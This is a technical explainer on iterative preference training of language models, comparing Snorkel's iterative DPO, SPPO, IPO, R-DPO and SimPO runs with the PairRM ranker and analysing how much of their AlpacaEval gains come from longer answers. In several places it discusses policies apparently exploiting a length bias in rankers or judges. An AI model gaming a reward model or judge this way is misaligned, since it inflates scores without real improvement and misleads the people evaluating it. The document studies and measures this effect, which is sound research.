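Snorkel warned in the model card that GPT-4 Turbo favors longer answers, that PairRM might do so too, and that the resulting longer answers could be among the reasons for the model's high rank. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues later confirmed that language-model judges in general favor longer answers. They attribute this to longer answers containing more information, which they separate from qualities such as correctness.

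By April, Tran was saying without the earlier "might" that PairRM favored longer answers and that this had encouraged the policy to write them. Snorkel had asked AlpacaEval's maintainers to adjust scores for length. The adjustment lowered the score of Snorkel's best entry by almost five points, and by 9 April the entry had fallen to 12th place. Newer models accounted for some of the fall, but Tran attributed more of it to the adjustment.

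Snorkel AI's published training data fits this account, as the files grow from 130.6 MB in the first round to 149.9 MB in the second and 182.2 MB in the third. File size is a crude measure, but if each round had about the same number of prompts, the policy was writing noticeably longer answers before the last round of DPO. *Accelerated Preference Optimization* describes the same feedback loop in its own runs, in which PairRM is more likely to choose longer answers, the policy learns to write them, and the next round starts with longer answers.

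Iterative DPO can raise win rates without making answers longer. Snorkel's model card left length control to future work, and a few months later *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) added a length penalty from the second round onward. Between the first and third rounds, its model's LC win rate rose from 29.4% to 50.5% while the average answer stayed at about 2,050 characters. That model started from OpenChat 3.5, a different 7-billion-parameter model, so its scores are not directly comparable with Snorkel's. Without effective length control, answers can become much longer. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), a study of the related method Direct Nash Optimization, an older Mistral 7B model gained 11.67 points of LC win rate against GPT-4o, but its average answer reached 7,506 characters, more than five times the original length.

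### The same recipe with different results

The model card omits several settings that affect the outcome, including the sampling temperature, the learning rate and DPO's $\beta$, and refers to a public training recipe from Hugging Face. Two groups chose their own settings while using the same starting model, prompts and ranker, and their results differ widely. Contextual AI, another company, also used this model, prompts and ranker, but replaced the DPO loss with KTO, which treats each answer as good or bad on its own instead of comparing two.

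| Training run | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, Wu and colleagues (best round) | 24.23% | 24.46% | 2,028 |
| Iterative DPO, Snorkel | 26.39% | 30.22% | 2,736 |
| KTO, Contextual AI | 29.71% | 33.23% | 2,521 |
| Iterative DPO, *Accelerated Preference Optimization* | 29.95% | 37.64% | 2,736 |

The LC win rates of the three DPO runs span almost six points, much more than the sampling error of roughly 1.5 points on each score. Answer length does not explain the whole spread. The strongest DPO run has exactly the same reported average length as Snorkel's model (which could be a coincidence or a copying error), and Contextual AI's model scores higher than Snorkel's with shorter answers.

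The amount of training partly explains the difference. The final model in *Accelerated Preference Optimization* was trained for four passes over its last batch of data, while Wu and colleagues carried each policy forward after one. But the two replications were already ten points apart in raw win rate after the first round, when both had been trained for a single pass. A smaller $\beta$ or a higher learning rate could produce such a gap. The way settings were chosen may also matter. Wu and colleagues picked the ones that PairRM scored highest on held-out prompts, which may not be the ones GPT-4 Turbo would rate highest.

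Snorkel's 26.39% is a poor baseline for judging new algorithms. *Accelerated Preference Optimization* proposes a variant of iterative DPO that pushes each update further in the direction it was already going. The variant reaches 31.73%, which is 5.3 points above Snorkel's model but only 1.8 above the paper's own iterative DPO model, so most of the apparent advantage over Snorkel comes from differences in how standard iterative DPO was run.

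## How does self-play preference optimization use the same ranker?

Snorkel's recipe uses PairRM to pick two of the policy's five answers, and DPO then trains on that pair without using how strongly PairRM preferred one to the other. Self-Play Preference Optimization does use the strength of the preference. It converts PairRM's scores into an estimated win rate for each answer, which sets a target for how much the answer's probability should change. Wu and colleagues used the same starting model, prompts and ranker as Snorkel. Their final model had a higher LC win rate than Snorkel's, and its answers were about a fifth shorter.

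### Preference as a two-player game

Both players in the game are policies. Each writes an answer to the same prompt, and the preference oracle gives the probability that one answer beats the other. A player's payoff is its chance of winning. The two chances add up to one, so whatever one player gains the other loses, which makes the game *constant-sum*. Let $\mathbb{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that an answer from policy $\pi$ beats an answer from policy $\pi'$, averaged over prompts and answers. SPPO aims for

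$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{P}(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The *Nash equilibrium* of the game is the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against any rival. Every policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%, but the equilibrium policy guarantees 50% against any rival.

If one answer to a prompt beats every other answer, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer, and the game adds nothing to ordinary reward maximization. The two differ when no answer beats all the rest. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock loses to paper, and the only safe strategy is a random mix. The review *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents such mixtures as a way to avoid breaking cycles arbitrarily. Wu and colleagues cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 work as evidence that people's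 choices sometimes form such cycles.

### From the game to a loss

A standard way to approach the equilibrium is the *multiplicative-weights update*, which Wu and colleagues take from Freund and Schapire's work of 1999. In round $t$, it raises the probability of each answer according to how often that answer beats the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\,\mathbb{P}(y \succ \pi_t\mid x)\big)}{Z_t(x)}.$$

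Here $\mathbb{P}(y \succ \pi_t\mid x)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a random answer from the current policy, $\eta$ is the step size, and $Z_t(x)$ rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If two answers have win rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and $\eta$ is 1, the update multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22.

The formula has the same form as the exact solution from which DPO is derived, with the win rate as the reward and $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$. A single round of SPPO is therefore ordinary reward maximization with a KL penalty. The game-theoretic part arises only between rounds, when the policy changes and so does every answer's win rate against it.

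Taking logarithms gives the equation that SPPO tries to satisfy:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} = \eta\,\mathbb{P}(y \succ \pi_t\mid x) - \log Z_t(x).$$

A language model has no table of probabilities to which this could be applied directly, so Wu and colleagues sample answers from $\pi_t$ and train the new policy to minimize the squared difference between the two sides. This requires values for the win rate and for $Z_t(x)$.

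The win rate comes from PairRM. For each of the $K$ sampled answers to a prompt, SPPO converts the relative scores into probabilities and averages them:

$$\hat{P}(y_i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma\big(s(y_i,y_k)\big).$$

Unlike DPO, SPPO is sensitive to any mismatch between $\sigma(s)$ and the real share of people who prefer an answer. If PairRM is overconfident on all prompts, the effect is roughly the same as using a larger $\eta$, but if it is overconfident only on some kinds of prompt, those prompts get too much weight.

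As for $Z_t(x)$, DPO cancels its rescaling factor by subtracting one answer's equation from another's. Wu and colleagues keep each answer's equation separate, so the factor stays. They could estimate it with more samples and more PairRM calls. They replace $\log Z_t(x)$ with the constant $\eta/2$ instead, which gives the final loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \eta\left(\hat{P}(y)-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2\right].$$

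An answer that wins half its comparisons has a target of zero, so its probability should stay the same. Answers that win more often should become more likely, and those that win less often should become less likely.

SPPO's constant $\eta/2$ is convenient, but it is the smallest value that $\log Z_t$ can take. The policy's average win rate against itself is exactly one half, and because the exponential function is convex, any spread around that average raises $\log Z_t$. The appendix by Wu and colleagues includes a case where the answers have a strict order and the better one always wins. There, $\log Z_t$ approaches $\eta$ as $\eta$ grows. With their setting of $\eta = 1000$, it is about 993, so the correct target for the best answer is about +7, while SPPO's is +500. The error is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the differences between their targets are still right.

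### How the loss differs from DPO and IPO

Wu and colleagues compare the losses in terms of two quantities, $a$ and $b$. $\beta$ times the change in the chosen answer's log-probability, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is $a$, and the same quantity for the rejected answer is $b$. For SPPO, $\beta$ is $1/\eta$. If the oracle is certain the chosen answer is better, the losses for one pair are as follows.

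| Method | Loss | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(a-b)$ | none: the loss keeps falling as $a-b$ grows |
| IPO | $(a-b-1)^2$ | wherever $a-b=1$ |
| SPPO | $(a-\tfrac12)^2+(b+\tfrac12)^2$ | only at $a=\tfrac12,\ b=-\tfrac12$ |

Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) in 2023. It works with preference probabilities and does not assume Bradley-Terry rewards. When the same response in a pair is always preferred, DPO can keep lowering its loss forever by widening the gap between the two responses, whereas IPO aims for a fixed gap.

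The DPO and IPO losses depend only on $a-b$, so they don't fix the level of $a$ or $b$. In the earlier case, the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 2 and the rejected answer's by 12, so with $\beta = 0.1$, $a=-0.2$ and $b=-1.2$. IPO's loss is zero and DPO's is 0.313, and both would be the same if the chosen answer had gained 5 and the rejected one had lost 5. SPPO's loss is 0.98 in the first case and zero in the second, and this difference is the main practical argument for SPPO.

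In theory, though, IPO is closer to the multiplicative-weights update than SPPO is. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) point out in *COMAL* that minimizing the IPO loss exactly, on random pairs from the policy, performs one step of the update without approximating $Z_t$. $Z_t$ cancels because of the gap that SPPO's designers object to. The equivalence depends on random pairs with labels drawn in proportion to the preference probabilities, so it doesn't cover the usual practice of training on the best and worst of five answers.

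### Three answers that form a cycle

Suppose a policy writes three answers to one prompt, and PairRM's relative scores are $s(A,B)=1.0$, $s(B,C)=0.5$ and $s(A,C)=-0.2$. A beats B, B beats C, and C narrowly beats A. No set of fixed rewards could produce these preferences. SPPO still gets one win rate per answer:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Win rate | Target with $\eta=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
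| A | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.450 | 0.560 | +60 |
| B | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.464 | −36 |
| C | 0.550 | 0.378 | 0.500 | 0.476 | −24 |

The targets are changes in the natural logarithm of a probability, so they imply enormous changes in the probability itself. Reaching the targets would mean multiplying A's probability by about $10^{26}$, even though A wins only 56% of the time, and dividing B's by several thousand trillion.

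If the policy could write only these three answers, each with probability one third, A's probability could at most triple, a log-ratio of 1.1. A real policy spreads its probability over so many answers that one answer's log-probability could rise from −120 to −60 and the answer would still be very rare. But the policy often writes winning answers, and they can't all gain that much because the probabilities must still sum to one after the update. If even one in a million of the policy's answers had a target of +60, no policy could meet all of the targets.

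So training cannot bring this loss close to zero. In practice, it moves the policy partway toward the targets and stops when the round's data run out. At the start of a round, every log-ratio is zero, and the gradient for each answer is proportional to $\hat{P}(y)-\tfrac12$. As Wu and colleagues also note, this matches policy gradient, a basic reinforcement-learning method, with the win rate as the reward and one half as the baseline. As long as the log-ratios stay far below their targets, SPPO should behave much like policy gradient. The learning rate and the number of steps then determine how far the policy moves, probably more than $\eta$ does. An $\eta$ of 1000 corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.001, a penalty ten times weaker than the 0.01 that worked best for DPO in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

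### What the convergence theorem covers

Wu and colleagues prove that their loop approaches the Nash equilibrium, but under conditions that their training runs do not meet. The theorem assumes that each round solves the squared-error problem exactly, with the true win rates and the true $Z_t$. It also requires a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. The guarantee covers the average policy $\bar\pi_T$, which answers each prompt with one of the $T$ policies picked at random. Under these conditions, the best win rate any rival could achieve against $\bar\pi_T$ exceeds 50% by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving that excess takes four times as many rounds.

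The inequality behind the proof shows how far this is from practice. For every rival policy $\pi$, with $\pi_1$ as the starting policy,

$$\mathbb{P}(\bar\pi_T \succ \pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1-e^{-\eta}}{2\eta} - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)}{\eta T}.$$

For a very small $\eta$, the first term is close to one half. At $\eta = 1000$ it is 0.0005, so the win rate that the inequality guarantees is at most 0.05%, which is too low to be useful. Suppose the rival always gives a particular answer that has a log-probability of −120 under the starting policy. The KL divergence is then 120, and guaranteeing a 45% win rate takes an $\eta$ of about 0.1 and about 48,000 rounds. SPPO used an $\eta$ of 1000 and ran for three rounds, so the theorem can't explain its benchmark scores, although it is a reason to try the loss.

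Nobody deploys the average policy either. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) calls this kind of averaging prohibitive for language models because it requires storing and running every past policy. The released SPPO model is the last policy, which the theorem does not cover.

The three answers above show how the last policy can miss the equilibrium, which is to give C about 57% of the time, A 30% and B 12%. If the policy starts at one third each and follows the exact multiplicative-weights update with $\eta=1000$, it gives A almost every time after the first round. C beats A, so after the third round the policy gives C almost every time. It switches to B after the eighth round and back to A after the tenth. A smaller step size makes the policy change more gradually, but the last policy still does not settle.

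Liu and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with the actual losses. They used three answers that beat one another in a cycle, with win probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and gave each algorithm plenty of samples. SPPO and iterative IPO both circled the equilibrium without reaching it. Iterative DPO jumped between policies that each gave a single answer almost every time. Their own algorithm, COMAL, converged. It penalizes moving away from a reference policy and updates the reference once progress stops.

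Whether real chat models circle in this way is less clear. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model for up to 42 rounds, with an 8-billion-parameter pairwise ranker instead of PairRM. Iterative IPO improved fastest at first, then fell behind the other methods while its answers quickly grew longer. The same ranker was used for training and evaluation, so a disagreement between ranker and judge can't be the cause. But overfitting to the training prompts would look much like a cycle, and the experiment did not include SPPO.

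### The training runs and their scores

Wu and colleagues followed Snorkel in using five answers per prompt and three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each, and they sampled at temperature 1. PairRM compared all five answers to estimate the win rates. To keep the comparison with iterative DPO fair, they then trained only on the answers with the highest and lowest PairRM scores. In the example above, that leaves A and B, with targets of +60 and −36, and discards C.

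Besides the Mistral model, they applied the method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger chat model from Meta.

| Policy | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, start | 17.11% | 14.72% | 1,676 |
| after round 1 | 24.79% | 23.51% | 1,855 |
| after round 2 | 26.89% | 27.62% | 2,019 |
| after round 3 | 28.53% | 31.02% | 2,163 |
| Llama 3, start | 22.92% | 22.57% | 1,899 |
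| after round 1 | 31.73% | 31.74% | 1,962 |
| after round 2 | 35.15% | 35.98% | 2,021 |
| after round 3 | 38.77% | 39.85% | 2,066 |

Both models improved in every round. Mistral made two thirds of its LC gain in the first round, when the only training answers came from the starting model, and Llama 3 made a little over half of its gain then. The Llama 3 result is more impressive because its LC win rate rose by almost 16 points while its answers became less than 10% longer.

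The final Mistral policy also scored 23.3 on Arena-Hard, 2.6 points above Snorkel's model. Its MT-Bench score of 7.59 was close to those of Snorkel's model and the starting model. On GSM8K it stayed near the starting model's score, while Snorkel's model dropped. Both models were trained with the same ranker, so something in the training loss, or in how far the policy moved, must have limited the drop.

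It is hard to say how much of this is due to SPPO's loss. SPPO's LC win rate is more than four points above the best iterative DPO round in Wu and colleagues' runs, but 1.4 points below the iterative DPO model from *Accelerated Preference Optimization*, whose answers were about a quarter longer. A well-tuned DPO run can evidently match SPPO on this measure. SPPO's better-supported advantage is that it reached a similar win rate with shorter answers.

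In an ablation, sampling two answers per prompt instead of five made almost no difference, with a final LC win rate of 28.26%. This is surprising, because with $K=2$ an answer's win rate rests on a single comparison and its tie with itself. The errors probably average out over 20,000 prompts. Using two answers reduces the number of PairRM comparisons per prompt from ten to one, and the policy generates 60% less text.

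### Does SPPO gain from non-transitive preferences?

Cycles could explain SPPO's scores only if PairRM's preferences contained them, the cycles reflected real human preferences, and training made use of them. There is little evidence for any of these conditions.

Wu and colleagues say that PairRM's relative scores are not guaranteed to be transitive, meaning that $s(A,B)+s(B,C)$ may differ from $s(A,C)$. This can happen without a cycle. If $s(A,B)=1.0$, $s(B,C)=0.5$ and $s(A,C)=0.9$, the scores don't add up, but A still beats both B and C, and B beats C. The statistics paper *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) distinguishes the two, since preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive. Wu and colleagues don't count how often PairRM's preferences form a cycle.

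Counting how often PairRM's preferences form a cycle would take little computation. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) includes a short proof that, without ties, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three answers. Five answers give ten groups of three to check, and an SPPO run already computes every comparison needed.

The closest measurement of non-transitivity is for LLM judges, not PairRM. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare each pair of three chat models' answers to AlpacaEval prompts, in both orders. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in quality and 8% when they were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were non-transitive on 21% to 23% of prompts, whichever models it compared.

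Deciding three comparisons by coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's cycles look mostly like noise. Xu and colleagues suspect that this judge cannot tell the answers apart and relies on biases such as favoring whichever answer comes first. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, they found no cycles in average win rates across 20 models. PairRM's rate could fall anywhere in this range, but it compares answers from a single policy, and these are close in quality, which should raise its rate.

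PairRM's own cycles could have similar causes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that pairwise rankers of this type still depend strongly on answer order even when the answers are shuffled during training. If a cycle comes from an order effect or an ordinary mistake, a policy that reflects it is fitting errors. *RSPO* (2025) adds a penalty to SPPO for moving away from a reference policy, and gives PairRM's inaccuracies as a likely reason the penalty helps.

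A more favorable reading is that some of PairRM's cycles could reflect real disagreement among the many people and GPT-4 whose pooled judgments it learned from, though nobody seems to have checked. Cycles can arise when one model combines several consistent points of view. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that this may be why language models' choices sometimes look incoherent.

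Even if the cycles are real, SPPO removes most of their effect within a round because it averages each answer's results into one number. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a game theory theorem that splits any set of pairwise scores into a transitive part, which works like ordinary rewards, and a cyclic part, which averages to zero over all opponents. For a few equally weighted answers, the reward in the transitive part is the PairRM score.

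In the example with A, B and C, the PairRM scores are 0.27, −0.17 and −0.10. They account for 0.43 of the score between A and B. The remaining 0.57 comes from the cycle, which is equally strong at each of its three steps, so the preferences are strongly cyclic. Yet deleting the cyclic part and recomputing the win rates from the three PairRM scores alone changes the targets only from +60, −36 and −24 to +66, −41 and −25. The training pair is still A and B. An ordinary reward model that gave A, B and C these scores as rewards would have led to almost the same update.

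Cycles can therefore matter only across rounds, as the policy shifts toward A and C's win rate rises in response. Three rounds give this little chance to happen, especially since each round used new prompts and the policy never returned to the same three answers. The $K=2$ ablation is also evidence against cycles as the explanation. Two answers cannot form a cycle, yet the LC win rate fell by only 0.27 points, well within sampling error. The ablation isn't conclusive, because cycles across many similar prompts could still influence the average.

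Later work built rankers to represent cycles. Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model represents each answer as a vector instead of a single reward and computes preferences from pairs of vectors, so it needs only one pass per answer. On test sets of cyclic preferences, it was almost always right, while a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than guessing. But Zhang and colleagues built those sets, which had 216 to 363 cases each, from conflicts between UltraFeedback's separate rating criteria. The result shows that the ranker can learn cycles when the data are full of them, but not how common cycles are in ordinary data.

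Huang and colleagues came closer to testing whether cycles help a policy. Their ranker has separate transitive and cyclic parts, and they train with a version of SPPO that starts with the transitive part and gradually adds the cyclic part. With a ranker based on a small Gemma model, their best policy reached an LC win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which they report is significantly better than SPPO with either a Bradley-Terry ranker or the General Preference Model. However, the ranker and the training schedule both changed, so either could be responsible. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the ranker benchmark, the same Gemma-based ranker improved accuracy by only 1.23%. It had a notable advantage on prompts with several equally good answers, but handling ties well is not evidence of cycles.

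A direct test would need only PairRM and two SPPO runs, one with the original win rates and one with win rates recomputed from the PairRM scores alone. If both runs had the same benchmark scores, SPPO's advantage over the DPO runs in the same paper would have to come from the loss and its settings.

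## How much of the gain was length and style?

Correcting for length removes about 40% of Snorkel's gain on AlpacaEval 2.0, 30% of SPPO's gain on Mistral and 8% of SPPO's gain on Llama 3. The table also includes two comparison runs by Wu and colleagues from the same Mistral model, one with iterative DPO and one with iterative IPO. All figures are for the policy after three rounds. A gain is that policy's win rate minus its starting model's, in percentage points. The share removed is the percentage by which the length-controlled (LC) gain is smaller than the raw gain.

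| Training run | Raw gain | LC gain | Share removed | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, Snorkel | 15.5 | 9.3 | 40% | +63% |
| SPPO, Mistral | 16.3 | 11.4 | 30% | +29% |
| SPPO, Llama 3 | 17.3 | 15.9 | 8% | +9% |
| Iterative DPO, comparison run | 8.7 | 5.2 | 40% | +31% |
| Iterative IPO, comparison run | 7.8 | 3.0 | 62% | +65% |

All five policies keep some of their gain, so by this measure none of them improved through length alone. But the share of the gain that each policy lost is only loosely related to how much longer its answers became. Answers from Snorkel and the IPO policy lengthened by about the same amount, but IPO lost a much larger share of its gain.

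Wu and colleagues argue that SPPO's stronger regularization keeps the policy from drifting toward long answers. That holds against IPO and Snorkel's model, but SPPO and the comparison DPO run ended with almost the same average length, 2,163 and 2,189 characters. The correction removed 4.9 points from SPPO and 3.5 from DPO. SPPO lost a smaller share of its gain only because its total gain was larger.

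### Why the shares are not a causal split

The comparison DPO run shows that the 40% can't be read as the part of Snorkel's gain that longer answers caused. After its first round, that run had gained 5.7 raw points and 6.7 LC points, so the share removed was minus 17%. Yet its answers had grown by 3%, which should have helped slightly, if anything.

The odd result arises because the correction compares a policy's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, which average about 2,050 characters, not with the starting model's. Mistral's original answers averaged 1,676 characters, so the correction raised its win rate by 2.4 points. After one round of DPO, the answers were still shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, and the correction raised the win rate by 3.4 points. Part of the increase in the correction probably comes from the logistic curve, which is steeper near 50%, so the same length effect adds more points for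 a policy that wins more often.

The main table also includes this starting bonus. The correction cuts Snorkel's gain by 6.2 points, 2.4 from raising the starting model's score and 3.8 from lowering the final model's. Llama 3 started with answers closer to GPT-4 Turbo's length and had a bonus of 0.35 points, which is one reason its share is so small.

These shares are also noisy, especially for the smaller gains. If IPO's LC gain had been one point higher, its share would have been 49% instead of 62%, and the sampling error on a single AlpacaEval score is already more than one point.

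An older experiment shows a deeper problem with splitting a gain this way. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies with PPO, the reinforcement learning method that DPO was meant to replace. Instead of using a learned reward model, they rewarded answers only for how close they came to a target length. According to simulated human judges, these length-only policies beat their starting models 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with a learned reward model.

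Training toward length must have changed more than the length of the answers, so that result doesn't prove that the gains came from length alone. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from each starting model and kept the longest, those answers won only 48%, 57% and 52% of the time, although on two of the datasets they were longer than the length-trained policy's answers. The other change may have been that training made the answers more descriptive. A length correction would leave that change in the score even though a preference for length had produced it.

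Singhal and colleagues also separated the two more directly, by sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measuring how much the reward rose within each band. Improvement within bands made up only 2% of the total reward gain on questions from the WebGPT dataset, 27% on synthetic dialogue and 53% on technical questions. These figures vary too much to carry any one of them over to PairRM, which none of these runs used.

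To estimate how much the same training would have gained if the answers had not grown longer, one needs a run that limits answer length.

### Did PairRM prefer longer answers?

Snorkel's engineer Hoang Tran and *Accelerated Preference Optimization* both attributed the growth in length to PairRM. When Wu and colleagues used PairRM to judge their finished policies, the third-round IPO policy beat the third-round SPPO policy. But the SPPO policy did better on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and on GSM8K, which doesn't use a judge. The IPO policy's answers were 28% longer, and Wu and colleagues believe that IPO had exploited a bias toward length in PairRM.

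This is a reasonable guess, but any other feature that PairRM overrates would produce the same disagreement. Best-of-16 reranking is a cleaner way to look for the bias because it involves no training. The policy generates 16 answers and PairRM selects one, so any change in average length comes from the selection.

| Policy | LC win rate, before → after reranking | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
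|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, start | 17.11% → 22.45% | 14.72% → 17.94% | 1,676 → 1,529 |
| Snorkel | 26.39% → 29.97% | 30.22% → 34.86% | 2,736 → 2,616 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79% → 28.71% | 23.51% → 27.77% | 1,855 → 1,901 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53% → 32.13% | 31.02% → 34.94% | 2,163 → 2,174 |

When PairRM chose among 16 answers, its picks were 9% shorter than average for the starting model and 4% shorter for Snorkel's final model. For SPPO, they were 2.5% longer than average after the first round and 0.5% longer after the third. A ranker with a strong bias toward length would have picked answers much longer than average. The result for the starting model matters most because that model wrote all the answers for the first round of training. If the reranked answers were sampled at a different temperature, that could explain some of the difference in length, but it would have to be masking a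 large bias for the usual explanation, that PairRM favors long answers, to hold.

In *SimPO*, which proposes a simpler alternative to DPO, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) built training pairs from the same Mistral model's answers, much as Snorkel did. They describe the chosen and rejected answers as comparable in length. This fits the first round of Wu and colleagues' comparison runs, where DPO's answers grew to only 1,723 characters and IPO's to 1,693.

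The big jumps in length came later, as when IPO's average answer grew from 1,693 to 2,660 characters in its second round. Meng and colleagues labeled only answers from the starting model, so their finding doesn't cover that round. PairRM might be neutral on length between the starting model's answers and still favor the longer of two answers from a later policy. The reranking results for Snorkel and SPPO are evidence against this, but Wu and colleagues list no reranked IPO policy. Comparing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in each round of Snorkel's published data would test this directly.

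Answers of 2,000 and 2,700 characters both run past PairRM's 412-token limit, which makes a simple preference for length even less plausible at these sizes. PairRM could still favor openings that tend to lead to long answers, such as an introduction to a list of ten steps. It also gives an answer the same score whether the text after the cutoff ends well or rambles and repeats itself, so its labels don't discourage the extra text.

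### How DPO can amplify a small difference

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) showed that DPO can make answers much longer even when the training labels barely favor length. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on human preferences. In the dialogue dataset, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a gap of 5%. For summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2 tokens. The DPO policies wrote answers that were, on average, about twice as long as those in the data.

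Their explanation concerns the implicit reward, the $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ term that DPO trains. This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers from the trained policy. The policy had moved toward answers that the training pairs didn't cover, and the learned reward was higher for longer answers there. Training with a smaller $\beta$, which lets the policy move further from the reference model, produced longer answers.

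Answer length grew mostly early in training. In the dialogue experiment, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass over the data, when the win rate also peaked. Park and colleagues suspect that the policy quickly learned to be verbose, which the GPT-4 judge rates higher, and then failed to learn subtler preferences.

Their remedy, R-DPO, charges the policy for length. It starts from the objective behind DPO and subtracts a penalty $\alpha$ for every token in the answer, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens:

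$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

This has the same form as before, with $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$ as the reward, so the exact solution also has the same form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\alpha|y|}{\beta}\right).$$

Solving for $r$ moves the penalty to the other side of the equation and changes its sign:

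$$r(x,y) = \alpha|y| + \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

As in DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels, but the length terms stay:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\right)\right].$$

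The plus sign in front of the chosen answer's length discourages long answers, although it can look as if it rewards them. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. The argument of $\sigma$ is then 1 before the policy has learned anything, so the loss starts at 0.313 instead of 0.693, and the pair's gradient weight is 0.27 instead of 0.50. The length difference already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the argument starts at −1 and the weight is 0.73, so the policy learns most from pairs in which the shorter answer won.

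In the dialogue experiment, the R-DPO policy had a higher win rate than the DPO policy after two epochs, and its answers were almost half as long. It also stayed closer to the reference model, with less than 40% of the DPO policy's KL divergence.

### The same PairRM labels with different losses

R-DPO had very little effect on PairRM's labels. Meng and colleagues trained the Mistral model with each of nine losses on the same set of PairRM-labeled pairs, in a single pass with no later rounds. The table shows results for five of these losses, with Snorkel's three-round model for comparison.

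| Loss | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,676 | 12.6 |
| R-DPO | 27.3% | 24.5% | 1,784 | 16.1 |
| DPO | 26.8% | 24.9% | 1,808 | 16.3 |
| IPO | 20.3% | 20.3% | 2,024 | 16.2 |
| SimPO | 32.1% | 34.8% | 2,193 | 21.0 |
| CPO | 23.8% | 28.8% | 3,245 | 22.6 |
| Snorkel, three rounds of DPO | 26.4% | 30.2% | 2,736 | 20.7 |

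R-DPO added 0.5 points of LC win rate to DPO here and 0.8 points on Llama 3, both within sampling error. It had little verbosity to reduce, because one pass of DPO had lengthened Mistral's answers by only 8%. Training on PairRM's labels doesn't necessarily make a policy wordy. On Llama 3, the answers became slightly shorter, going from 1,920 characters to 1,883, while the LC win rate rose from 26.0% to 40.3%.

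A second fix, dividing DPO's log-ratios by the length of each answer, gives clearer evidence about the labels. Meng and colleagues tried it on a Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback's own answers and ratings, where they report a strong length bias, and the LC win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0%. On the PairRM-labeled pairs, the same change lowered the LC win rate from 26.8% to 21.7%, as one would expect if PairRM's labels had little length bias.

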